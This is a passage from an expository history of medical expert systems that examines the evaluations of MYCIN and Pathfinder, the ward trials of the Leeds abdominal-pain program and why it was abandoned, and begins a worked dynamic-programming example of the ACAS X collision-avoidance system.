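MYCIN came first, but by only 2 ratings out of 80, on ten patients. This is good evidence that it prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists, but not that it did better. Its three prescriptions that failed to win a majority were all for penicillin, in cases where at least half of the evaluators preferred other drugs or a combination. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every pathogen, but with more drugs. They prescribed two or three in eight cases, and in six of those, one or none would have been enough.

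The ratings were an unreliable standard. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student, reanalyzed them and found that two evaluators picked at random would disagree 4 times in 10 about whether a prescription was acceptable. Letsinger also scored the evaluators' own choices by matching them to prescriptions that the other evaluators had rated. The evaluators averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than all ten prescribers, including MYCIN. By the standards of the field, 65% was therefore a high score, and the earlier goal of 90% was probably unattainable for anyone.

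MYCIN did this well despite its faulty arithmetic, probably, Adams thought, because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the numbers mattered by rerunning the ten meningitis cases with the certainty factors rounded to coarser scales. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 changed the list of suspected organisms in three cases and the treatment in none. When the only values left were 0, 0.5 and 1 (and their negatives), the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. One drug often works against many organisms, so a mistake about the organism does not always change the prescription.

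### Why MYCIN was never used on a ward

Yu and colleagues thought that MYCIN could be valuable to doctors with little experience of particular infections. They called for studies in a clinical environment to find out whether doctors would accept the program, how it would affect patients and what it would cost. The team never did those studies, although MYCIN was fully working and a clinical test would have taken little extra effort. The program's knowledge covered only some infections, Yu and another specialist were leaving Stanford, and money to extend the program was hard to find. The computer scientists had also become more interested in fixing its technical shortcomings in new projects.

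The researchers were finally put off because they expected doctors to reject the program for practical reasons that had little to do with its advice. MYCIN ran on a large shared computer with no connection to a hospital's records, so a doctor would have had to sit at a terminal and type answers to a long series of questions about each patient. The blinded test could not measure this burden, because the researchers ran the consultations themselves from summaries.

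*The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps in developing an expert system. MYCIN had completed step four, a structured test of its advice. Step five is to find out whether the intended users accept the system, and step six, field testing, is to run it for an extended period in a real setting. According to the chapter, essentially no expert system had been formally assessed at step five. The chapter argues that taking the steps in order is useful because, if users reject a program whose advice has already tested well, its developers can look for the cause elsewhere, for instance in the time it takes to use.

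### Pathfinder's three inference methods

Pathfinder could tolerate less error than MYCIN. It had to distinguish among 51 diseases, using more than 100 features visible under a microscope and over 30 clinical and laboratory findings. David Heckerman and his colleagues knew little about reasoning under uncertainty when they began building it, and they based its first inference method on the Dempster-Shafer theory of belief, which was popular in their research group.

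Dempster-Shafer theory allows evidence to support a group of hypotheses without dividing the support among them. Gordon and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, introduce it with a jaundiced patient who has hepatitis, cirrhosis, a gallstone or pancreatic cancer. Suppose one finding points to a problem inside the liver, meaning hepatitis or cirrhosis, with a strength of 0.6. The theory gives that pair a "mass" of 0.6 and leaves the other 0.4 with the full list of four, as belief not yet committed to anything. Now suppose a second finding counts against hepatitis with a strength of 0.5, and so supports the group of the other three diseases. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses and gives each product to the diseases that the two groups have in common:

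| | Cirrhosis, gallstone or cancer (0.5) | Any of the four (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hepatitis or cirrhosis (0.6)** | Cirrhosis: 0.30 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.30 |
| **Any of the four (0.4)** | Cirrhosis, gallstone or cancer: 0.20 | Any of the four: 0.20 |

Belief in cirrhosis is now 0.30, the mass assigned to cirrhosis alone. Belief in hepatitis is 0, although half of the mass is still compatible with it. If two groups had no disease in common, the rule would discard the product of their masses and scale up the remaining masses.

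The Pathfinder group used only a fragment of Dempster-Shafer theory. They considered each disease separately, and a finding could support the disease or leave belief uncommitted, but could not count against the disease. Heckerman later called the result "naive Dempster-Shafer" and described it as a warning about what novices can do with a confusing literature.

Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied Pathfinder's medical knowledge, initially thought the program performed fairly well. Then the group switched it to Bayes' theorem without telling him. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Meanwhile, researchers at workshops on uncertainty in artificial intelligence were arguing that the choice of inference method made no significant difference in large, real systems. Heckerman (1988) tested that claim in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference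 Methods*.

All three methods used the same numbers from Nathwani: the prior probability of each disease d, and the probability of each finding f in patients with that disease.

**Simple Bayes** assumes that the findings are conditionally independent given each disease:

P(d | f₁ … fₙ) = P(d) × P(f₁ | d) × … × P(fₙ | d) / (the sum of the same product over all diseases)

**Odds-likelihood** compares each disease with all the others together:

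odds of d after the findings = prior odds of d × P(f₁ | d) / P(f₁ | not d) × … × P(fₙ | d) / P(fₙ | not d)

where P(f | not d) = [P(f) − P(f | d) × P(d)] / [1 − P(d)]. (Heckerman's paper has P(f) as the denominator here, evidently a misprint.)

**Naive Dempster-Shafer** first uses Bayes' theorem to find the probability of the disease given each finding alone, and then combines the results:

belief in d = 1 − [1 − P(d | f₁)] × … × [1 − P(d | fₙ)]

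The odds-likelihood and naive Dempster-Shafer figures for all the diseases usually do not add up to 1, so the program rescaled them.

Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%, and a patient has two findings that are each four times as likely without the disease as with it. The prior odds are 1 to 9. Under simple Bayes, the first finding makes them 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%, and the second makes them 1 to 144, or 0.7%. Odds-likelihood gives the same answers when the only alternatives are having the disease and not having it. Naive Dempster-Shafer also gives 2.7% after one finding, but after two it gives 1 − (36/37)², or 5.3%, before rescaling. The second finding nearly doubles the computed belief in the disease, even though it is evidence against it. Ten such findings would bring the belief to 24%, when the true probability is about one in nine million.

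Irrelevant findings distort the result even more, because each one counts the prior again. Ten findings that are equally common with and without the disease would raise belief from 10% to 65%. A finding that rules out the disease has no effect, since it multiplies the expression by 1.

For two findings, the naive Dempster-Shafer formula is the same as MYCIN's x + y − xy. It reproduces Bayes' theorem when x and y are certainty factors of the form 1 − 1/λ. The Pathfinder group had used probabilities for x and y instead, so every finding that did not exclude a disease counted as support for it.

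Odds-likelihood has a subtler fault, which MYCIN's formula shares. It assumes that findings are independent among patients who have the disease and also among those who do not. With more than two diseases, the second assumption almost never holds if the first does, because the group without the disease is a mixture of patients with different diseases. Each finding makes some of those diseases less likely, which changes the mixture and so the probability of the next finding.

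Heckerman illustrates the effect with three equally likely diseases and findings that each occur in 80% of patients with disease 1, 60% with disease 2 and 20% with disease 3. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives probabilities of 95% for disease 1 and 5% for disease 2. Odds-likelihood, after rescaling, gives 57% and 43%. Both methods rank disease 1 first, but odds-likelihood makes the diagnosis look much less certain than it is.

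### The experiment

Heckerman chose 26 cases at random from those that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani, with no diagnosis appearing twice. This selection favored rare diseases, and Nathwani considered 70% of the cases harder than average. A pathology resident looked at the slides and entered every important feature. Nathwani worked from the resident's list, so he had no more information than the program. He first gave his own probabilities for the diseases, then saw the results of the three methods in random order. He rated each result from 0 to 10 for how well it matched his beliefs, and revised his probabilities if he wished.

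In two cases, Nathwani found the lists of features confusing, and simple Bayes and odds-likelihood gave every disease a probability of zero. Heckerman understandably left these cases out, but this excluded two failures of the better-rated methods.

To measure harm, Heckerman asked Nathwani to imagine having each disease and receiving each possible diagnosis, right or wrong. Some mistakes do little harm. A patient with a viral infection who is diagnosed with cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. But if Hodgkin's disease is misdiagnosed as a viral infection, the patient's chance of cure may fall from 90% to less than 20% before the error is discovered.

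Heckerman put all these consequences on one scale, the micromort, which is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. Nathwani's answers implied that he would pay about $10 to avoid one micromort. He would pay $100 to avoid the antibiotics, so they counted as 10 micromorts. With 51 diseases, there were 2,601 combinations of disease and diagnosis. Grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook reduced these to 676. Building the scale took about 20 hours.

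The best diagnosis for each case was the one with the highest expected utility under Nathwani's revised probabilities. Each method's diagnosis was the disease it ranked highest by belief, and its loss was the extra harm expected under those probabilities compared with the best diagnosis. The averages give more weight to common diseases.

| Method | Best diagnosis, out of 24 cases | Average loss in micromorts | Nathwani's rating, out of 10 |
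|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

Naive Dempster-Shafer left the average patient worse off than the other methods did by nearly 10,000 micromorts, equivalent to an extra 1% chance of death. The losses varied enormously from case to case, but a statistical test indicated that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). Heckerman therefore refuted the claim that the choice of method makes no difference in a large system. Nathwani's rating of 0.03 also shows that his earlier, informal approval was unreliable.

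This result refutes less than it seems to, because the version of Dempster-Shafer theory tested contained a plain mistake. A version that let findings count against a disease might have done much better. Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood differ in theory and often gave different probabilities, but they tied on both measures of the decision. Nathwani preferred simple Bayes overall, but the evidence for a real difference in his ratings was weak by the usual standard (p = 0.07), and he preferred odds-likelihood in 5 of the 24 cases. Heckerman suspected that in those 5 cases simple Bayes had become overconfident by counting related findings twice, and that odds-likelihood had made the same error but partly offset it by its tendency to flatten its answers.

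The rule for choosing a diagnosis mattered just as little. When Heckerman had simple Bayes choose the diagnosis with the highest expected utility instead of the most probable disease, the average loss fell by only 20 micromorts. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability was on diseases with the same treatment and outlook. On the example ward, by contrast, infection was never the most probable explanation of an alarm, but treating for it was the right decision.

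Other laboratory comparisons are consistent with this. In the gastroenterology study that Fox and Krause relied on, rules and Bayes' theorem were about equally accurate. *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages* (1992) cites earlier research showing that, under some independence assumptions, certainty factors and a Bayesian method rank hypotheses in the same order. A program that reports only its top hypothesis would then give the same advice with either method. The assumptions matter, because Adams had found a case where certainty factors reversed the order.

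Nathwani was a demanding judge, but he was not independent, because he had supplied the probabilities that all three methods used. The experiment measured how closely their conclusions matched his own, so it could not reveal a mistake he had made both in building the program and in judging the cases. Heckerman chose this comparison because he wanted to judge decisions by the information available, not by luck. But the true diagnoses were known, and counting how often each method found them would have been a useful second check.

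### Better probabilities

Simple Bayes with the expected-utility rule still lost 811 micromorts per patient compared with Nathwani's best diagnosis. At his rate of $10 per micromort, removing that loss would have been worth about $8,000 per patient. One likely cause was that many findings were related. The group had already merged the obvious pairs, such as the size and distribution of areas of dead tissue, but less obvious connections remained.

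A belief network can represent these connections with arrows between related findings, and can also handle Mr. Holmes's earthquake correctly. Shortliffe himself came to favor this approach. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe (1992) argued that it overcomes many limitations of certainty factors.

Heckerman and Nathwani first tried and failed to draw a network for all of lymph-node pathology. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes how they succeeded by breaking up the task. Nathwani compared two similar diseases at a time and drew a small graph of the features that distinguish them, and Heckerman's method then joined the graphs. This took about 40 hours. Nathwani also grouped diseases in which a feature was equally common, which cut the number of probabilities he had to estimate from 75,000 to 14,000.

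The new version, Pathfinder IV, covered more than 60 diseases. Heckerman used expert ratings and a measure of harm like the one in the earlier experiment to compare it with Pathfinder III, which still treated the findings as conditionally independent. He concluded that the gain in accuracy was well worth the extra work. This is a fairer test of whether theory matters than the comparison with naive Dempster-Shafer, because both versions used Bayes' theorem correctly and differed in how realistic their assumptions were.

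In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, Ng and Abramson (1990) examined how precise the program's probabilities had to be. They added random errors to all the probabilities of findings given diseases, creating five altered versions of the program for each size of error. They then ran 60 "classic" cases with known diagnoses on each version.

| Typical size of error (standard deviation) | Correct diagnoses |
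|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 87.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% |

Accuracy was 88.3% when all the diseases had equal priors and no errors were added. When random numbers replaced Nathwani's probabilities, the program could hardly distinguish diseases.

These results look very different from MYCIN's, and from the 1996 study in which Pradhan's team found that structure mattered much more than precise probabilities. The kind of error may explain part of the difference. An error of 0.005 barely affects a probability of 0.5 but can make a probability of 0.001 several times larger, and diagnosis often depends on findings that are very rare in some diseases. The tasks also differed. MYCIN could be wrong about the organism and still choose the right drug, whereas Ng and Abramson counted every wrong diagnosis as a failure, even if the treatment would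 have been the same. If they had measured the loss in micromorts, the decline might have been much less steep.

### What a pathologist would have done

Pathfinder was meant to help community pathologists with difficult cases, which they normally sent to an expert like Nathwani. In ordinary use, a pathologist would enter a few features, and the program would suggest others to look for. Heckerman left this exchange out of his experiment so that the quality of the suggestions would not affect the comparison of inference methods. The resident entered everything at once and never saw the program's suggestions. The experiment therefore excluded help that a pathologist might have valued more than a better probability, such as a prompt to look again for a feature they had missed.

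The gap of nearly 10,000 micromorts also depends on the assumption that each patient receives the diagnosis the program ranks first. A pathologist who saw an absurd list from naive Dempster-Shafer might have ignored it and sent the slides to an expert, and the patient would have come to no harm. A pathologist might also have overruled simple Bayes in some of the 17 cases where it was right. To find out how the program's advice affected diagnoses, Heckerman would have had to give it to pathologists and compare their diagnoses with those of pathologists working without it.

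## The Leeds abdominal pain program

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds, England, developed a program around 1970 to diagnose acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began within the past week. The program was simpler than MYCIN and, unlike MYCIN, was used to advise doctors on wards. A later study of the program covered 16,737 patients in eight hospitals.

About half of the patients who come to hospital with acute abdominal pain have no serious cause and recover without treatment. Roughly a quarter have appendicitis and need an operation before the appendix bursts (perforates). Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, put the death rate at 1.7% with a perforated appendix and 0.3% without. Surgeons therefore often operate when in doubt, and in up to a quarter of operations they find nothing that needed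 emergency surgery. Operating more readily reduces perforations but increases needless operations, so a fall in only one of the two is weak evidence of better diagnosis.

### A form, a database and a formula

The doctor filled in a paper form with about 36 items, including the patient's age, where the pain began, how long it had lasted, and whether the abdomen was tender or rigid. Hasman (1999), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, explains that the team first checked whether different doctors interpreted each item the same way. The team dropped the items that failed this check and wrote exact definitions for the rest.

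The computer compared the completed form with a database of past patients. It used Bayes' theorem, assuming conditional independence, to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses, one of which was "non-specific abdominal pain". The assumption is false for some items, such as tenderness and rigidity, which often occur together because inflammation causes both.

When the team also replaced the frequencies in the database with doctors' own estimates, the program became significantly less accurate. Fox and Krause later argued that precise frequencies are hard to collect and often bring little benefit, but at least for abdominal pain, the benefit justified the effort of collecting them from real patients.

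### The first trials

De Dombal's team tested the program on 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit in Leeds between January and December 1971. In this silent running, the program used what the registrar, a middle-ranking surgeon, had found at the first examination. Its most probable diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, and the house surgeons, the most junior doctors, were right in 72.2% of the cases they diagnosed.

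In some ways the comparison favored the doctors. Senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The researchers also counted the program as wrong for eight patients whose conditions were not on its list and for two patients because the doctors could not agree on what to enter. The surgeons performed more than 20 needless operations and kept six patients with appendicitis waiting over eight hours for surgery. If they had followed the program blindly, they would have performed six needless operations and would not have delayed surgery for anyone with appendicitis.

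A later report covered 552 patients from a trial that ended in August 1972. The program was right in 91.5% of cases and the senior doctors in 81.2%. But the doctors improved markedly during the trial. The share of appendixes that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and needless operations became much rarer. After the trial, both rates rose back toward their old levels.

These percentages are based on small numbers, since the unit saw only about eight patients with appendicitis a month. The program's advice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because for at least the first 11 months the doctors treated their patients without seeing it. The trial had also changed their work by requiring them to collect a standard set of findings and give a diagnosis that researchers would later check, and the improvement faded when the checking ended.

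### Eight hospitals

The largest study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), tested whether the program would work in ordinary hospitals, with doctors who had never used a small computer. (This Adams was a consultant in Leeds, not the critic of MYCIN's certainty factors.) The hospitals ranged from the north-east of England to the south coast. Each got a desktop computer, usually a Commodore PET or an Apple IIe, with a database of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

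The researchers compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period, before the system arrived, with 12,662 from a test period when doctors could use it.

| Measure | Baseline period | Test period |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor missed a need for emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
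| Appendix perforated before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Surgery on patients with non-specific pain who came through the emergency department | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Dangerous decision, such as delaying necessary surgery by 24 hours | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Every difference except the one in deaths was statistically significant. A gap in deaths at least this large would arise by chance about one time in three (p = 0.34), so the study provides no good evidence that the system saved lives. The fall in perforations is more convincing because needless operations also fell, when they should have risen if surgeons had only become quicker to operate. The doctors seem to have become better at telling which patients needed an operation.

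Patients with non-specific pain also spent less time in hospital, 3.3 days on average instead of 4.0. At three hospitals that had the computer in the emergency department, the share of patients admitted fell from 56% to 47%.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the system's effect from the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. The mix of patients does not seem to have changed much, since 63% of patients at those three hospitals had non-specific pain in the baseline period and 64% in the test period. Results also improved in much the same way at each hospital, which makes a purely local cause, such as one new surgeon, unlikely. A national trend toward better care could still have contributed, though the earlier relapse in Leeds counts against this, because such a trend would not have reversed when one trial closed.

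The accuracy figures have another weakness. The researchers counted the first doctor's diagnosis as correct if it matched the diagnosis at discharge. Staff who knew the first diagnosis may have been inclined to keep it, particularly when the patient had no operation and there was therefore no tissue to examine. The perforation rate is less open to this bias because surgeons can see a perforation during surgery.

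Part of the gain also came from doctors recording a diagnosis where they would previously have written none. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients with no recorded diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. This drop could account for at most 12 of the 20 percentage points by which the first doctors' accuracy rose. Wrong diagnoses also became less common.

### Separating the form from the computer

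In four of the hospitals, the researchers tried to find out which part of the system was responsible. They divided 112 doctors into four groups, all of which used the structured form. The first group had only the form, the second could also use the computer, the third instead received reports on how accurate their diagnoses had been, and the fourth had both the computer and the reports.

| Support | First doctor's diagnosis correct |
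|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback | 68% or more at every hospital |

The form alone was followed by a rise of 11 points, the computer added 8, and feedback added at least 3 more. More than half of the improvement with the form and computer together therefore appeared when doctors had only the paper form. In a statistical model of the results, Adams and colleagues found that forms and computers contributed about equally.

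People often work better when they know somebody is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Adams and colleagues thought that introducing the parts of the system in stages corrected for it. This is reasonable for the comparison between doctors with and without computers, because the researchers were studying both groups. It doesn't work for the first 11 points, which combine the effect of the form with the effect of taking part in a study, because the doctors started both at the same time.

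The groups were also smaller than they appear from the patient numbers. They differed in the support given to doctors, and each had only about 28 of the 112 doctors, so a few unusually good doctors could have shifted a group's average. Doctors could also have picked up habits from colleagues in other groups at the same hospital, which would have made the computer's contribution look smaller than it was.

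In these hospitals, the program's leading diagnosis was right for 68.2% of the 5,739 patients whose data went through the computer and whose final diagnosis was known. This was far below the 91.8% of the first trial and only a little above the 65.3% that the first doctors to see patients achieved over the whole test period. The surgical teams reached 74.2% after their investigations. The program would have reached just over 70% if doctors had also used it for patients whose diagnosis they considered obvious.

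The computer also produced a diagnosis for fewer than half of the test-period patients, about 5,750 of 12,662. When the trial design called for using the program, doctors ran it themselves in 44% of cases and a research assistant ran it in another 30%. If only the patients with a computer diagnosis had benefited, the first doctors' accuracy with them would have had to rise by about 43 percentage points to produce the overall gain of 20. A rise that large is hard to believe, because the program itself was right in only 68% of cases. Much of the improvement must have occurred in patients without a computer diagnosis.

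### Tests at other hospitals

Whipps Cross Hospital in London supplied nearly a third of the patients in the 1986 study. In 1992, J. Wellwood and colleagues published a separate analysis of the hospital's results to find out where the benefit came from. Liu and colleagues describe this as a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign groups of patients, here grouped by doctor, to different kinds of support. It was the only study of the effect on patients and decisions that met their review's standards.

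At the largest of the eight hospitals, doctors without a decision tool admitted 42.8% of their patients, while doctors with one of three combinations of support admitted between 34.2% and 38.5%. There was no clear difference in perforated appendixes (p = 0.19) or needless operations (p = 0.46), the two results that had looked best in the eight hospitals together. Only about 6% of the patients had appendicitis, so one hospital may have had too few of them to show a difference.

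The evidence on admissions may also be weaker than a randomized trial would provide. The 42.8% is exactly the rate that Adams and colleagues give for Whipps Cross in the baseline period, and the two reports' totals differ by a single patient. The patients "without a tool" were therefore probably those seen before the system was introduced. If so, only the comparison between kinds of support was randomized, and the fall in admissions is another before-and-after result.

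At Whipps Cross the program identified 82 of the 130 patients who had appendicitis, while unaided doctors identified 103. The program raised fewer false alarms, wrongly suggesting appendicitis in 98 of 1,855 other patients, compared with 149 for the doctors. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 13 comparisons between various tools and unaided doctors. They concluded that such tools might help to confirm appendicitis but should not be used to rule it out.

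Sutton's Scottish study, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), reached the harshest conclusion, that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. It tested a Bayesian program called CAD-A on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The program was 48% to 59% accurate and an amended version was 56% to 62% accurate, while the doctors were 65% accurate throughout. Liu and colleagues list CAD-A separately from the Leeds system, so the result is more direct evidence about the Bayesian method than about the Leeds software.

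| Test | Cases diagnosed by program | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior) |
| Leeds, to August 1972 | 552 | 91.5% | 81.2% (most senior) |
| Eight hospitals, 1986 | 5,739 | 68.2% | 65.3% (first to see patient, all test-period cases) |
| Three Scottish hospitals, 1989 (CAD-A) | 6,962 | 48–59% | 65% |

The rows differ in the kinds of patients and the seniority of the doctors, so they do not measure a steady decline, but they fit a wider pattern. Liu and colleagues compared tools by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. In the first Leeds trial, the program identified 84 of 85 patients with appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in 9 of the 217 others. The ratio is (84/1) / (9/208), or about 1,940. When an independent team tested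 the program on 77 patients in 1987, the ratio was 2.9.

Across all the tools in the review, the ratio was about eight times higher in tests at the site where a tool was developed than in tests elsewhere. It was three times higher when the developers did the testing than when others did. The review estimated these two effects separately, but they overlap because developers tend to test at their own hospital.

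Hasman gives two reasons why the program worked less well outside Leeds. Family doctors in different areas refer different kinds of patients, which changes the prior probability of each disease. Doctors in different places also used the same medical terms in different ways. A finding that Leeds doctors recorded only when it was severe might appear on most forms elsewhere, which would make the database's frequencies for that finding wrong there. The team had dealt with this problem in Leeds by defining the items and training the doctors, and needed to repeat the training wherever the program was used.

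### Little gain from better algorithms

*The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, a paper from the 1990s, found that allowing for connections between symptoms brought no significant gain in accuracy, even though the Leeds program's independence assumption was false. It compared methods ranging from purely statistical ones to programs built on medical knowledge, using 1,270 stored cases of abdominal pain with a suspected gynecological cause. Bayes' theorem with conditional independence came close to the best achievable accuracy.

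A "nearest neighbors" method did at least as well. It finds the past patients who most resemble the new one and uses their diagnoses. The paper recommends it for its accountability rather than its accuracy. A doctor who doubts the answer can look at the earlier cases behind it, but would find a product of 36 probabilities much harder to check.

Liu and colleagues likewise found no evidence that a tool's accuracy depended on its method of reasoning. In one study they included, researchers trained four kinds of neural network (programs that learn patterns from examples) on patients with abdominal pain and tested them on other patients. The networks identified between 51 and 80 of the 92 patients with appendicitis, while doctors identified 86. But the best network raised fewer false alarms than the doctors, 36 against 58 among about 365 patients.

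These results seem to conflict with Heckerman's finding that Pathfinder improved when it allowed for related features. Symptoms of abdominal pain may contain too little information for a better formula to help much. The conflict may also arise because these results measure accuracy. Double counting, which Liu and colleagues also note in simple Bayesian programs, can make the leading diagnosis look too certain without changing which diagnosis leads. The accuracy score stays the same, but a doctor who reads 99% where the true figure is 80% may stop looking for other causes. A comparison of calibration might therefore have favored the more elaborate methods.

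### Why most hospitals stopped using it

In 1987, seven health districts in north-west England began a trial of computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain. After 12 months, only two were still using it routinely. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports interviews with chief executives, the consultants in charge and clerical staff about why this happened. The main reasons it gives are a lack of support from consultants, negative attitudes among junior doctors, and too little clerical help. Accuracy was not among them, though consultants who doubted the program's answers would have had reason to withhold support.

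Time was a problem even in the hospitals that did well. After the 1986 study, 94% of the doctors who answered a survey thought the system, with some changes, should be more widely available, but 30% said it took too long when they were busy. Hasman puts the time at five minutes per patient on a desktop computer. A doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day would spend 75 to 100 minutes on it if every patient needed it. Paid assistants did some of this work in the study, so the program was more burdensome for hospitals that adopted it without an assistant.

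Doctors also tend to use advice only when they feel unsure. Hasman cites a later study of emergency doctors treating fractures, who were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time. If consulting a program is optional, doctors will not use it in many of the cases where they are confident but wrong, whereas a form required for every patient gets filled in whether or not they have doubts.

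By 2006 hardly anybody used the Leeds program, according to Liu, Wyatt and Altman (2006), in *Decision tools in health care*.

### What probably helped the patients

In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review published the same year as the Scottish test, Sutton (1989) criticized earlier studies for poor design, bias and selective reporting, but accepted that patients had fared better after the system was introduced. Sutton attributed much of this improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those instead of the computer.

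The printed form could help a tired junior doctor notice that they had forgotten to ask where the pain began or to check for rigidity. The definitions also gave doctors a common standard for what to write down, so the senior surgeon who read the notes later had better information. This may be why the surgical teams improved along with the junior doctors. Feedback helps with later patients, because a doctor who learns that several patients sent home with "non-specific pain" came back with appendicitis can examine the next one more carefully.

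The Leeds group later tested whether doctors needed the computer's advice on each patient. In *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991) compared structured forms, computer advice during diagnosis, and computer-based teaching packages at one urban and one rural hospital. Doctors who had the forms and a teaching package did at least as well as those who had the forms and the computer's advice. A teaching package contains no information about the patient being diagnosed, so its benefit must have come from what the doctors had learned.

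Sutton's dismissal of the computer still goes further than the evidence. The 8-point gain from adding computers to forms in 1986 is the best sign that the advice itself had some value, and a program can be useful even if it is less accurate than the doctor. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, a doctor is right about 65, a program is right about 55, and both are right about 45. The program is then right about 10 patients whom the doctor gets wrong. If the doctor reconsiders whenever their diagnoses differ, keeps all the correct diagnoses and recovers half of those 10, accuracy rises to 70%. If the doctor always accepted the program's diagnosis, accuracy would fall to 55%. Sutton's test measured only the program's accuracy, so it could not distinguish between these two outcomes.

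The form probably helped patients most, with smaller contributions from feedback and the computer's advice. Their individual effects on perforations are less certain than their effects on diagnosis. Adams and colleagues themselves thought it simplistic to credit the computer with the whole improvement, since the package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work correctly. Liu and colleagues estimated that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer program. They recommended comparing the two directly to find out which benefits patients more.

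## ACAS X: advice to pilots on avoiding collisions

Jet airliners have so few mid-air collisions that nobody can judge advice on avoiding them by counting collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate at about one in 650 million flight hours. Unlike the Leeds researchers, who could count burst appendixes among thousands of patients, the designers of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) had to rely on a mathematical model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

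ACAS X is the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft around the world must carry. Both systems are a last safeguard if flight planning and air traffic control fail to keep two aircraft apart. A traffic alert prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The pilots usually fly the maneuver themselves.

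### From rules to a table

TCAS follows rules that start by extending the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close together, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest maneuver in that direction that gives enough separation. Engineers added many more rules to deal with poor sensor data and unusual encounters. According to Katz and colleagues, changing any of these rules could affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict.

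ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes an early version. Its designers supplied a list of costs and a probabilistic model of how the aircraft move. In the model, the other aircraft (the "intruder") speeds up or slows its climb or descent at random, and pilots take varying times to respond to advice. A near collision has a very large cost, an advisory has a small one, and strengthening an advisory or reversing its direction adds extra cost. The best action has the lowest expected cost, which is the same as the highest expected utility.

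Each action changes which positions the aircraft can reach later, so the number of possible paths is extremely large. Dynamic programming avoids following every path by starting at the moment when the aircraft would meet and working backward.

### A two-step example

Suppose an aircraft is one level above an intruder and will pass it in two steps' time. They collide if they are on the same level then. Without an advisory, the separation has an 80% chance of staying the same during a step, a 10% chance of growing by one level and a 10% chance of shrinking by one. If the system advises a climb, there is a 90% chance that the pilot responds in time and adds one level. Otherwise the separation stays the same. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and each advisory a penalty of 20. Should the system advise a climb now or wait?

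The calculation begins with the last step:

| Separation with one step left | Expected cost of no advisory | Expected cost of an advisory | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 20 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 120 | Advise |
| One level | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 20 | Advise |
| Two levels | 0 | 20 | Wait |

The lowest costs in the three rows are 120, 20 and 0. The computer uses them as the costs of reaching those positions when it considers the step before. For the aircraft that starts one level above the intruder, the two options cost:

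wait: 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 120 + 0.1 × 0 = 28

advise a climb: 20 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 22

The system should therefore advise a climb now. If the designers raise the penalty for each advisory to 60, the expected total penalty is 64 for waiting and 66 for advising now, so the system should wait. Waiting reduces the average number of advisories per encounter from 1.1 to 0.9, but raises the chance of a collision from zero to 1%.

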